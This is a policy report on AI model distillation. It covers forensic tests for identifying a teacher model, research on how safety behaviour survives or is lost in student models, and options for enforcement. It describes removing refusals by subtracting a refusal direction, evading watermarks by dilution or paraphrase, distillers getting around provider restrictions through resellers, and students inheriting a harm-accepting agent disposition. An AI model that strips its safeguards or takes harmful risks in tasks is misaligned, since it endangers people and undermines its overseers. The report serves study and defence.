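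With this score, the method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. In one test, the right teacher ranked first after the student had trained on only 32 of its answers. The tester didn't need the distiller's prompts, since programming questions worked almost as well as mathematical ones for students trained on mathematics. When the distiller had asked the teacher for an unusual format, the method identified the teacher for only two of four students, or three if the tester first showed each candidate teacher some of the student's answers.

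Rawat and colleagues also tested seven models whose developers had openly distilled R1, six from DeepSeek and one from the s1 team. The method picked R1 from ten candidates every time. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method never picked R1.

That is a serious limitation for the cases that matter most to Washington, because the leading American providers hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic could run the test with Claude's full traces, but outsiders could not repeat it. Even the full traces might be the wrong text to use if the distiller had trained on summaries, or on reasoning it had asked Claude to reconstruct.

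The result also depends on the reference model. For an instruction-tuned student of GPT-OSS-120B, replacing the usual reference with a base model from the same family reduced the method's accuracy from 100% to zero. An earlier checkpoint used as the reference may also have learned from the same teacher. If Moonshot had already trained an older Kimi model on Claude's answers, a comparison with that model would understate Claude's influence on K3.

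### When the real teacher isn't on the list

Picking the best match from a list assumes that the real teacher is on it. An investigator usually doesn't know whether it is, so Rawat and colleagues also look at the gap between the two highest-scoring candidates, which is 0.38 in the example above. A real teacher should score well above the other candidates, so they report distillation only if the gap is significantly larger than a set threshold on two different sets of prompts and the same candidate scores highest on both.

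The threshold is hard to choose. The one that worked best on the laboratory students gave the right result in 65 of 76 trials, but in only 15 of 28 on the models distilled from R1. With a threshold set using other R1 students, the method detected six of the seven and produced no false positives when the researchers took R1 off the list.

The method did produce false accusations with unfamiliar teachers. When the researchers set the threshold without any students of a particular teacher, then removed that teacher from the list, the method wrongly identified a different one in 5 of 19 cases. A newly released American model would be unfamiliar in this sense. Its provider could reduce the risk by distilling the model into test students and using them to set the threshold.

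### QwQ, R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three models or model families whose teachers, if any, are unknown. They call the results preliminary because the method assumes a single teacher whose answers the developer used in the last stage of fine-tuning. The method also requires the suspected student's token probabilities, which anyone can compute from open weights but many APIs don't provide.

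The clearest result involves two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba released a preview of its QwQ-32B model in November 2024 and the final version in March 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in between. R1 stood out as the most likely teacher of the final version when the preview was used as the reference.

For R1, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ preview ranked near the top, even though o1 is not on the three American agencies' list of DeepSeek's teachers. However, the reference was an older DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters, so R1's score reflects everything DeepSeek changed since then, including the web pages used for V3.

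A second test looked for o1's unusually frequent use of special characters. The researchers scored o1's text as written and again with those characters replaced by plain codes, then measured how much the replacement raised the loss relative to the reference model. The increase was 0.06 to 0.07 for students they had deliberately distilled from o1, at most 0.04 for models they did not expect to have learned from it, and 0.94 for R1. R1's figure is so far above the known students' that the old reference model may be distorting the result. For GPT-OSS-120B, changing the reference from GPT-2 XL to a smaller GPT-OSS model cut the figure from 0.83 to 0.32.

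GPT-OSS also shows how the main method can mislead. No suitable earlier checkpoint was available, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models, but it is at least as plausible that GPT-OSS, R1 and the QwQ preview all resemble o1, which OpenAI is free to use as a teacher. o1 itself ranked low, perhaps because it hides its original reasoning.

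### A hundred shadow models

A court would want to know how often a test accuses an innocent developer. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, estimate this by training "shadow models", stand-ins for the suspect whose history the tester knows. They trained 50 on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, without the teacher's help. They then measured how well the suspect predicted the teacher's reasoning and checked which group it resembled. The p-value, the chance that an independently trained model would look at least as suspicious, is:

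p = (1 + k) / (M + 1)

M is the number of independent shadow models, and k is how many of them match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does. If M is 50 and k is 0, p is 1/51, or about 0.02. At that level, the test detected every distilled suspect. A single answer provided almost no evidence, but the combined evidence from 500 questions completely separated the distilled models from the independent ones.

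The experiment used a teacher model with 7 billion parameters and suspect models with 3 billion. A p-value of 0.001 would require at least 999 independent shadow models, which would cost too much if each had to resemble Kimi K3. The test also assumes that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the tester. Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training weakened the signal, but the test still detected distillation in those suspects at a 5% threshold.

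The choice of innocent models also matters. A model trained on a different reasoning model's traces would belong to neither group, so the experiment doesn't show how the test would classify it. Developers probably train this way more often than they use no other model at all.

Chen and Du also assume that the provider has identified the suspect's queries in its logs and uses them for the test. Such a provider already has most of the evidence of access, and the test could supply the missing evidence linking those queries to the finished model.

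### Marking the teacher's answers

A provider can make a student easier to recognise by watermarking the teacher's answers beforehand. One method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, with a different division for each pair of preceding tokens. The teacher slightly favours green tokens, and a student trained on its answers picks up a weaker version of the same preference. An unrelated model would choose green about half the time, so a tester can calculate a cautious p-value:

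p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

Here n is the number of places tested and g is the share of green tokens. Even a slight preference for green tokens becomes convincing evidence if the tester can collect enough text. If a suspect model chooses green 51.5% of the time, p is 0.64 after 1,000 places but 0.01 after 10,000.

Favouring green tokens everywhere makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues adapted antidistillation sampling, the defence described earlier, to favour mainly green tokens to which a small stand-in student already assigns high probability. A real student should learn these most easily. At the same teacher accuracy on primary school mathematics, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. It also worked when the real student came from a different model family than the stand-in.

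Marking can still lower the quality of the teacher's answers. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues made the pattern so strong that the teacher solved only 52% of the problems, which no provider would accept for ordinary customers. They suggest marking only the answers sent to suspected distillers, but the evidence then weakens as the distiller mixes in unmarked text.

Other watermarks leave the probabilities of individual words unchanged and use the key only to replace the random numbers that determine each choice. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) studied whether a tester can detect this kind of watermark in a suspected student from its answers alone. Their method feeds the answers to a small separate model and calculates which way training on them would push its weights. It does the same with text that the teacher generated under the real key and under 999 decoy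 keys. It then removes the directions common to all models doing the same task and ranks the keys by how closely their remaining directions match the suspect's. If the suspect has no connection to the watermark, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of 1,200 student models when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. An older method that counts favoured tokens detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. Most of the undetected students had failed to learn the task, so they would have been of little use to a distiller.

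The largest of these students had 8.2 billion parameters, and the signal had clear weak points:

- **Dilution.** When 10% or less of the training answers carried the watermark, the method did no better than chance.
- **Further training.** Fine-tuning on other reasoning data reduced detection to 1–2% at a false-positive rate of 1%, though reinforcement learning did little harm.
- **Subject.** For students trained on mathematics with the harder watermark, detection at the same rate was 83% on similar problems, 10% on primary school problems and 4% on code.
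- **Rewriting.** Paraphrasing the teacher's answers before training also hid the signal.

A serious distiller would do several of these things anyway, since developers normally mix data from different sources and keep training after distillation. Access to the student's weights helps a lot. Another test, which uses the weights and the distiller's training text, still detected at least 82% of the students that had gone through the further training. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, but an investigator would rarely have the training text.

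### The Treasury Secretary's watermarks

Treasury Secretary Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July 2026 that officials were finding American watermarks in many Chinese models, which made it sound as if the government had evidence of this kind. He said officials would be "looking at that in the coming days or week", according to The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. He named no companies and gave no technical evidence, according to *Bessent warns Chinese AI firms could face US sanctions over IP theft*. As of early December, the government had apparently not published a test, an error rate or a list of the models involved.

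The timing makes Claude an unlikely source. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) came out on 14 August, more than three weeks after the interview. It describes a watermark for "future" Claude models, introduced to comply with the EU's AI Act. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the answers Moonshot used could not have contained that watermark.

Google's Gemini is a better candidate. Google DeepMind tested a watermarking method on some of Gemini's traffic and published it in 2024, and Anthropic's method is a version of it. A student model trained on enough watermarked Gemini answers might carry a trace of the pattern, though nobody seems to have reported finding one. A provider could also have used a secret fingerprint. Or Bessent may have used "watermark" loosely to describe models that use an American model's name or phrases, which would be much weaker evidence.

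The day after the interview, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI had not found an identifying mark of its own in those models.

China's commerce ministry took a harder line than Chinese officials had at the Chengdu meeting. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the ministry's statement as a flat denial that Chinese companies had distilled American models. In CSET's translation, the ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and did not account for how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. The timing argument has some merit for Fable and K3, but none for older Claude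 models.

A similar claim about a model trained in 2027 would be easier to check. By December 2026, Anthropic had extended its watermarks to many older models, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. It offers a detector to regulators, law enforcement agencies and others. But the detector checks whether Claude processed a text, and a student model's answers would contain only a diluted form of the watermark. Code also carries less of the watermark than prose because it allows fewer word choices, and coding is one of the skills distillers most want.

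### From the teacher's text to the company's account

Even if a test shows convincingly that a laboratory in Hangzhou trained its model on Claude's text, the laboratory could have obtained that text without opening a false account. It might have downloaded a published dataset, as anyone can with the s1 team's Gemini traces, or bought conversations from a reseller. Claude's style could also have come through another model. For example, the s1 team's later student learned from R1, and R1 may have learned from o1.

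The tests differ in how well they rule out innocent explanations. Rawat and colleagues' method can identify a teacher after 32 examples, so a small amount of stray text might produce a match. The method in *Watermark Basins* misses students when only a tenth of their fine-tuning data is marked. A positive result from it is therefore more incriminating, because a few Claude answers scraped from the web probably wouldn't cause one, though a large purchased dataset could.

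None of these tests covers every use of a teacher. If Zhipu had Claude clean up text by other authors, a watermark in the result would show that Claude had processed the text, not that the ideas or skills came from Claude. A laboratory that used Claude only to grade its model's answers might leave no pattern.

Records of requests and accounts can identify who obtained a model's answers, but an outsider has to trust the provider's description of those records. Just Security cites an OpenAI disclosure that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models" and used third-party routers to get round OpenAI's restrictions. Anthropic's public case also rests mainly on requests and accounts. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation, and supporting that claim did not require testing a finished model.

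| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives its name as Claude | Claude's name was in its training data | How much Claude text there was and where it came from |
| A reference-based or shadow-model match | The developer probably trained on text like the teacher's | Whether the text came from another model with a similar style |
| A watermark used for all customers | The developer trained on text the teacher wrote or edited | Who obtained the text and how |
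| A fingerprint used for one group of accounts | The developer trained on answers sent to those accounts | Whether it ran the accounts or bought the answers |
| Account, network and payment records | Who was behind the accounts | Whether that company trained on the answers |

A fingerprint unique to one group of accounts would come closest to linking the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic's ordinary watermark can't do this, because it contains nothing that identifies a user or an organisation. A provider could give each suspected network its own watermark key, then test later models for traces of each watermark. This would mean secretly altering answers for customers who might be innocent, and nobody seems to have tried it on a commercial model.

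In an American civil case, the provider would generally have to show that its account was more likely true than not. A p-value of 0.001 means that an unrelated model would produce such a strong match about once in a thousand tests, not that the defendant is 99.9% likely to be responsible. A provider that tested hundreds of models under several keys might well get such a match by chance. The defendant would also want assurance that the provider had not chosen the key after seeing the results, which the provider could give by depositing the key with a neutral expert before the suspect model came out.

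H.R. 8283 also defines an attack partly by how a company queried a model, so testing the finished model would not be enough by itself. The Entity List's existing standard of reasonable belief is easier to meet, but officials may still choose not to act. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel's grounds for listing it were DeepSeek's support for China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). The panel had already accepted the case against DeepSeek, so better evidence of distillation would probably not have changed the outcome.

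## Do safety properties survive distillation?

One argument for controlling distillation is that it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but it gave no test results. Recent experiments support the claim for refusals. A student model rarely learns to refuse from its teacher's ordinary answers, and it can lose refusals through further training. The experiments partly contradict the claim for broader habits, such as caution about harming people, which a student can pick up even from answers to science questions. Either way, the student's developer can add safeguards, and anyone who has the weights can remove them.

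### Filters, refusals and dispositions

Suppose a customer asks Claude for help breaking into a hospital's network. A filter, which is a separate program on the provider's servers, may block the request. If it doesn't, Claude may refuse because it was trained to. Now suppose Claude is working as an agent on a legitimate task and finds a password that nobody meant it to have. There is no harmful request to refuse, so whether Claude uses the password depends on a broader disposition.

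A teacher model's filter cannot pass to a student, because the distiller never receives it and the teacher's answers don't contain it. But the filter can keep a distiller from distilling some skills, as Zhipu found when it tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills. The student's developer can build a filter for a model it hosts, though people who download the weights can run the model without one.

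### Why refusals get lost

A student model can't learn refusals from training data that contains hardly any. The distillation campaigns Anthropic described in February mostly targeted skills such as coding, and Claude has little reason to refuse a request to fix a spreadsheet program. When Claude does refuse, the distiller's ordinary quality checks will probably remove the refusal, because it doesn't solve the problem or pass the software tests.

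Distillers can also choose which subjects their models should avoid. DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and other politically sensitive subjects. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects, which would suit the Chinese government.

Most student models already refuse some requests because of their own developer's training, and distillation can weaken those refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studies three small models trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. Half of the training loss came from the reference answers and half from matching a larger teacher's probabilities. The paper compares plain text with the chat format, which adds markers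 showing where each user and model turn begins. It also includes students trained on the same instructions without a teacher. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer on two standard tests.

| Student and test | Before | No teacher, chat format | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
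| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Distillation in the chat format made every student less safe on both tests. But in three of the six rows, training without a teacher did slightly more damage. Much of the loss of safety therefore seems to come from further training on harmless conversations, whoever wrote them. Plain text usually did much less damage, but it also improved the students' general usefulness less, so a distiller has a reason to prefer the chat format.

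The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. A model's internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, h, and a "refusal direction" is the average difference between its activity on harmful and harmless prompts:

r = mean(h for harmful prompts) − mean(h for harmless prompts)

Gemma's refusal direction had a similarity to the original of 0.53 after distillation in the chat format and 0.99 after distillation in plain text, where 1 means no change. Distillation in the chat format also roughly halved the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction, so the model had become worse at distinguishing them.

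This experiment used the teacher's probabilities, so a customer who gets only text from an API could not reproduce it exactly. But the results without a teacher suggest that text alone can do similar damage.

### Better answers with worse explanations

Refusal tests can miss harm that appears in a model's reasoning. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell when a correct answer depends on recognising a real difference between demographic groups. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as director of religious education, but an employer shouldn't consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. Training Llama-3-8B on explanations from a DeepSeek model, followed by a repair stage, raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%.

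Before the repair, however, the student's explanations had become more harmful than the original model's on 435 of 1,624 test questions. In the diocese example, the student gave the right answer but added that Catholics had superior moral understanding. The teacher's explanations had such problems on only 2.0% of questions, so the student had not simply copied them.

Pan and colleagues then trained the student on safer explanations, which reduced the number of worsened cases to 119. By their description, they used the flagged test questions for this training, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller. The experiment provides little evidence about weapons or hacking, the dangers that Anthropic emphasises, but it shows that a student can acquire a safety problem that its teacher mostly lacks.

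### Copying refusals on purpose

If ordinary data leaves refusals out, a distiller could collect them deliberately. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open-weight students on its answers. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was unsafe.

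| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all of o1-mini's answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts, yet two of its students became clearly less safe. The Llama student's small increase in unsafe answers could be due to chance. Larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

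The researchers blame part of the damage on answers that are safe but close to dangerous subjects. These made up a third of o1-mini's answers and included careful discussions of controversial history and attempts to handle unsafe role-play. A student may learn to engage with such subjects without learning the judgement that keeps the teacher's answers safe. Training only on short, simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training, but Gemma still became less safe.

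The simple refusals also lowered Llama's accuracy on primary school mathematics from 70% to 61%. The safety test contained only harmful prompts, so it could not show whether the students had started refusing harmless ones.

### Traits hidden in unrelated answers

All this suggests that safety is hard to copy, but some traits pass to a student without anyone trying. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the trait from the lists, then trained another copy of the same model on them. That copy came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B.

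The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose a small change Δ to those weights turned the original model into the owl-loving teacher. The student starts from the original weights and takes one training step to match the teacher's outputs. If J records how much each output changes when each weight changes, and the loss is the squared error between the outputs, then:

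student's step = η JᵀJΔ

student's step · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Here η is the step size, a positive number. The second line means that the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves partly towards it, whatever the prompts are about. Training on the teacher's numbers can therefore move the student towards loving owls. The guarantee covers only one step from a shared starting point, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains.

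Loss of safety can pass in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's refusals by subtracting its refusal direction from its internal activity. They had it answer harmless prompts and trained a copy of the original model on the answers. To measure the transfer, they divided the student's loss of safety by the teacher's. The most heavily altered Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, against 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher:

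(60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4) ≈ 0.61

About 61% of the teacher's loss of safety passed to the student through harmless questions and answers. For Llama-2-7B, the highest figure was 32%, and almost none of the loss passed to the student until the teacher had become very unsafe. These are rough estimates because the test had only 100 harmful prompts.

Safe behaviour can also pass through data that isn't about safety. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied several models that had become harmful after training on narrow sets of bad advice. When these models were then trained with a safe teacher that had the same base model, their harmful behaviour fell almost to its original level. Unsafe teachers had a weaker effect in the other direction. One group of Llama teachers gave harmful answers 83% of the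 time. Their students did so 58% of the time when trained on the teachers' answers to varied harmless questions and 26% when trained on their mathematics solutions, compared with about 7% for the original model. Askin and colleagues suggest that safety came back more easily because the models had already had extensive safety training.

### Students built on a different base

Anyone who distils Claude through an API must train a student built on a different base model. If subliminal learning required the teacher and student to share a base model, we could infer little from it about what Kimi or Qwen might inherit from Claude.

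*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect little transfer between models with different bases. The paper found that a trait such as loving cats corresponds largely to one direction in the teacher's internal activity, and that a student with the same base learns a similar direction. Different models represent the same idea in different ways, so the traces that help one model learn a trait may not help another. In an indirect test, adding OLMo's own direction for a trait to its internal activity made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait had written.

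Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base helps greatly but isn't necessary. They tested animal preferences in small models across many training settings. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the typical size of the effect when it did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs |
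|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

A random list of numbers from Claude would therefore probably teach Kimi very little about Claude's character. Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student could also learn from the teacher's probabilities, but customers of the leading providers often get only text.

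Ordinary answers may transmit more of a model's behavior than numbers do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested a setup much closer to commercial distillation. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when this helped it achieve a goal, and another to avoid such risks. Both versions and the original model then answered the same science and technical questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

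They trained students with different base models on these answers, then put each student in charge of business tasks where it could reach its goal by accepting a stated risk to people. The table shows how often two of the students chose to avoid the harm.

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B (IBM) | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

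A third student, from the French company Mistral, showed the same order. The students of the cautious teacher avoided harm more often than they had before distillation, so a teacher's caution can improve a student even when the distillation questions have nothing to do with safety. The teacher's caution also made these students less willing to take useful actions when only property was at risk.

The students' willingness to answer harmful requests, however, did not consistently follow the teacher's disposition. A student of Claude might therefore acquire some of its caution as an agent without learning to refuse the same requests. The size of any such effect is hard to predict, because Tang and Yen deliberately trained contrasting dispositions into the teachers, and a second family of teachers had a much weaker influence.

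A distiller would struggle to remove these traits by inspecting the text. The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions, often at ordinary words such as "how" or "held". Leaving those positions out of training reduced the difference between the students by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. Some difference also remained when another model rewrote the answers.

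A teacher can also influence a student by choosing its training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a model to select 25,000 pairs of answers from 740,000, favouring pairs that subtly reflected a chosen trait. Training on these pairs made students more sycophantic or misaligned, and such effects can also occur in students with a different base model. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, so its models may have acquired some of Claude's preferences in a similar way, although Claude would not have been selecting for a hidden trait.

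### What safety tests of Chinese models can show

The most direct way to check the claim that distillation loses safeguards would be to test the models companies release. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak than the American models it compared them with. That is a good reason for a hospital or ministry to be careful with them, but it doesn't show that distillation made them easier to jailbreak.

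A model's refusals may be weak because its developer did little safety training, or because training on the developer's own harmless data weakened them. Outsiders can't distinguish these causes from distillation, for the same reason they can't measure how much distillation contributed to DeepSeek's abilities.

Chinese models do not always perform worse on safety. Several of the experiments tested released models before changing them, which allows a rough comparison. Lower figures are safer.

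| Source and test | Alibaba's models | American and French models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, harmful prompts in ten languages | Qwen3-8B: 5.7% | Gemma-2-2B: 5.0%; Llama-3-8B: 12.5% |
| Budathoki and colleagues, SORRY-Bench | Qwen2.5-3B: 36.3% | Gemma-2-2B: 16.0%; Llama-3.2-3B: 26.7% |
| Tang and Yen, SORRY-Bench | Qwen3-32B: 29.1% | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B: 54.3% |

Qwen3-32B answered far fewer harmful requests than the Mistral model, while Qwen2.5-3B answered more than either American model of similar size. These models are older and smaller than those in Anthropic's recent accusations, and most of the prompts are easier to refuse than a determined jailbreak. Still, the results are too mixed to safely infer that a model was distilled because it refuses poorly, or that it will refuse poorly because of its developer's nationality.

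### Do lost safeguards justify controlling distillation?

The case for controlling distillation is strongest where people use a model without modifying it. Most of these users don't know how to change a model's behaviour, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison protects against impulsive or unskilled misuse. A company that uses an agent to run its accounts probably won't alter the agent's dispositions either. Distillation could therefore cause harm if it produces capable models that are careless by default, even though a skilled attacker can already remove a model's safeguards.

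Preserving the teacher's refusals would do little to stop such an attacker once the student's weights were public. König and colleagues found a model's refusal direction using only about 300 example prompts. Subtracting it made Qwen comply with nearly all harmful requests, without retraining. The same method should work on many open-weight models, whether or not their developers used distillation. An argument based only on the fact that safeguards can be removed would therefore apply to American open-weight models too.

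Distillation may make the student model more capable. If Claude's answers give an open-weight model useful hacking skills six months sooner than it would otherwise have had them, attackers also get those skills sooner, even if the model initially refuses to use them. Policymakers worried about this should ask which dangerous abilities the student gained and how soon it would have gained them anyway. The loss of the teacher's refusals matters less here, and a control aimed at preserving them would leave most of the risk in place.

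A developer can train its student to refuse harmful requests without the teacher's help. In *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), the researchers made a copy of a model refuse almost everything by adding the refusal direction to its internal activity, then used that copy as a teacher. They identified 50 tokens typical of the copy's refusals. Finally, they had the original model answer 100 harmful prompts and trained it to match the copy's probabilities for those tokens only.

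The method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful answers across seven safety tests from 4.6% to 1.5%, and hardly changed the model's general abilities. For Llama-3-8B, the rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a distiller always has for its own student.

American providers could still share examples of safe answers with distillers. A short refusal reveals almost nothing about how to write software or solve equations, so a provider would lose little by publishing a good collection. But the benefit would depend on how distillers trained their models on it. Tang and Yen further trained a student of the original Qwen3-32B on a publicly available safety dataset. Training it to imitate the dataset's answers raised its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 21% to 60%. Training it to prefer the better of two answers, with prompts from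 the same dataset, lowered the rate to 7%.

A rule that required distillers to include safety data could therefore make their models less safe while appearing to solve the problem. Requiring a safety test of the finished student model would make more sense, at least where a provider has agreed to the distillation and can set conditions. Moonshot and Alibaba could write a hundred harmful prompts in an afternoon, so if their models don't refuse harmful requests, a shortage of American safety data is unlikely to be the reason.

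## Who could enforce a control, and where would it leak?

Several companies and governments each see only part of a distillation campaign. A model provider sees the questions and answers but does not always know who is asking. A payment firm knows who paid, and a data centre operator knows how many chips a customer rents, but neither can see what the customer trains. The provider can do the most to stop a campaign, because it can refuse to answer. But distillers can get round a refusal by going through resellers or foreign subsidiaries, or by using answers that other people have already collected.

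### Passports and daily limits

Opening an account with a model provider usually requires little more than an email address and a payment method. Anthropic now also asks some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, a check that typically takes under five minutes, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. In June, a spokesperson said the requirement applied only to a small group whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

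Checking every customer would take far more work than checking only suspects. In a proposed rule for cloud companies, published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes to identify a customer, verify the identity and keep a record. At that rate, checking the 10 million accounts in the earlier illustration would take about 1,700 people a full year, while checking only the 72,700 accounts that the imaginary detector flagged would take 12 people. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, whose software is presumably much faster, but a provider would still save a great deal by checking only suspects.

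A passport shows that a real person opened the account but not who will use the answers, and a reseller could pay people to pass the check. SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud companies, predicted that determined actors would evade the proposed rule by using false identities or third parties, and that identity theft might increase as a result.

Nationality is a poor guide too. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who said they lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that Anthropic's policy has depended on location and ownership since 12 November. Some users said Anthropic closed their accounts after they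 showed a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude.

Students, security researchers and start-ups probably bear more of this burden than most customers, because Anthropic tightened its checks on the kinds of account that distillers had abused. It doesn't accept a student card as identification, and a small company with investors in several countries may struggle to document who controls it.

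A provider could limit volume instead of checking identity. SCSP reports that the Alibaba campaign of April to June used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days:

28.8 million exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

An agent can use that many turns on a single software repair. Some accounts must have been much busier than average, so a daily limit would catch those. But a limit of 13 exchanges would stop many ordinary programmers, while the campaign's operators could keep going by doubling their accounts.

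### What cloud companies and payment firms can see

Cloud companies sell access to American models on their own platforms and rent out chips that a distiller could use to train a student model. The NSA, CISA and FBI list remote cloud providers among the routes distillers use to reach American models.

Proposals to make these companies identify their customers first dealt with access to chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended such checks so that the US government could see who was developing frontier models. The 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies verify foreign customers, require their foreign resellers to do the same, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

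SIIA objected that a cloud company can normally see only how much computing power a customer uses and on what kind of equipment. It also asked BIS to exclude fine-tuning from the reporting requirement. Because distillation depends on fine-tuning, that exclusion would defeat the purpose of a rule on distillation.

Estimates of the cost differ widely. BIS expected the whole industry to spend between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low figure assumes the rule would affect only about 25 companies. SIIA took the 5.2% of revenue that American banks spent on customer checks in 2019 and applied it to the cloud industry's $48.6 billion, which gives about $2.5 billion. SIIA's estimate is probably too high, because banks also have to monitor and report suspicious payments.

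Small firms would find the checks hardest to afford, but exempting them would create a gap. BIS rejected an exemption in 2024 for that reason. It noted that about 99% of the roughly 1,800 American telecommunications resellers had fewer than 500 employees, though it didn't know how many of them sold cloud services. IAPS proposes that NIST write a common defence framework, mainly to help smaller model providers, cloud platforms and resellers that lack the expertise to build their own.

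Payment firms already have to know their customers. A card company could notice one card paying for hundreds of subscriptions and refuse the next one at little cost. But it can't distinguish a distiller from an employer buying accounts for its staff. Many reseller customers presumably pay through Chinese services, which American officials can't instruct. Some accounts may leave no useful payment record because their sellers obtained them through promotional offers or theft.

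### Eighty thousand relays

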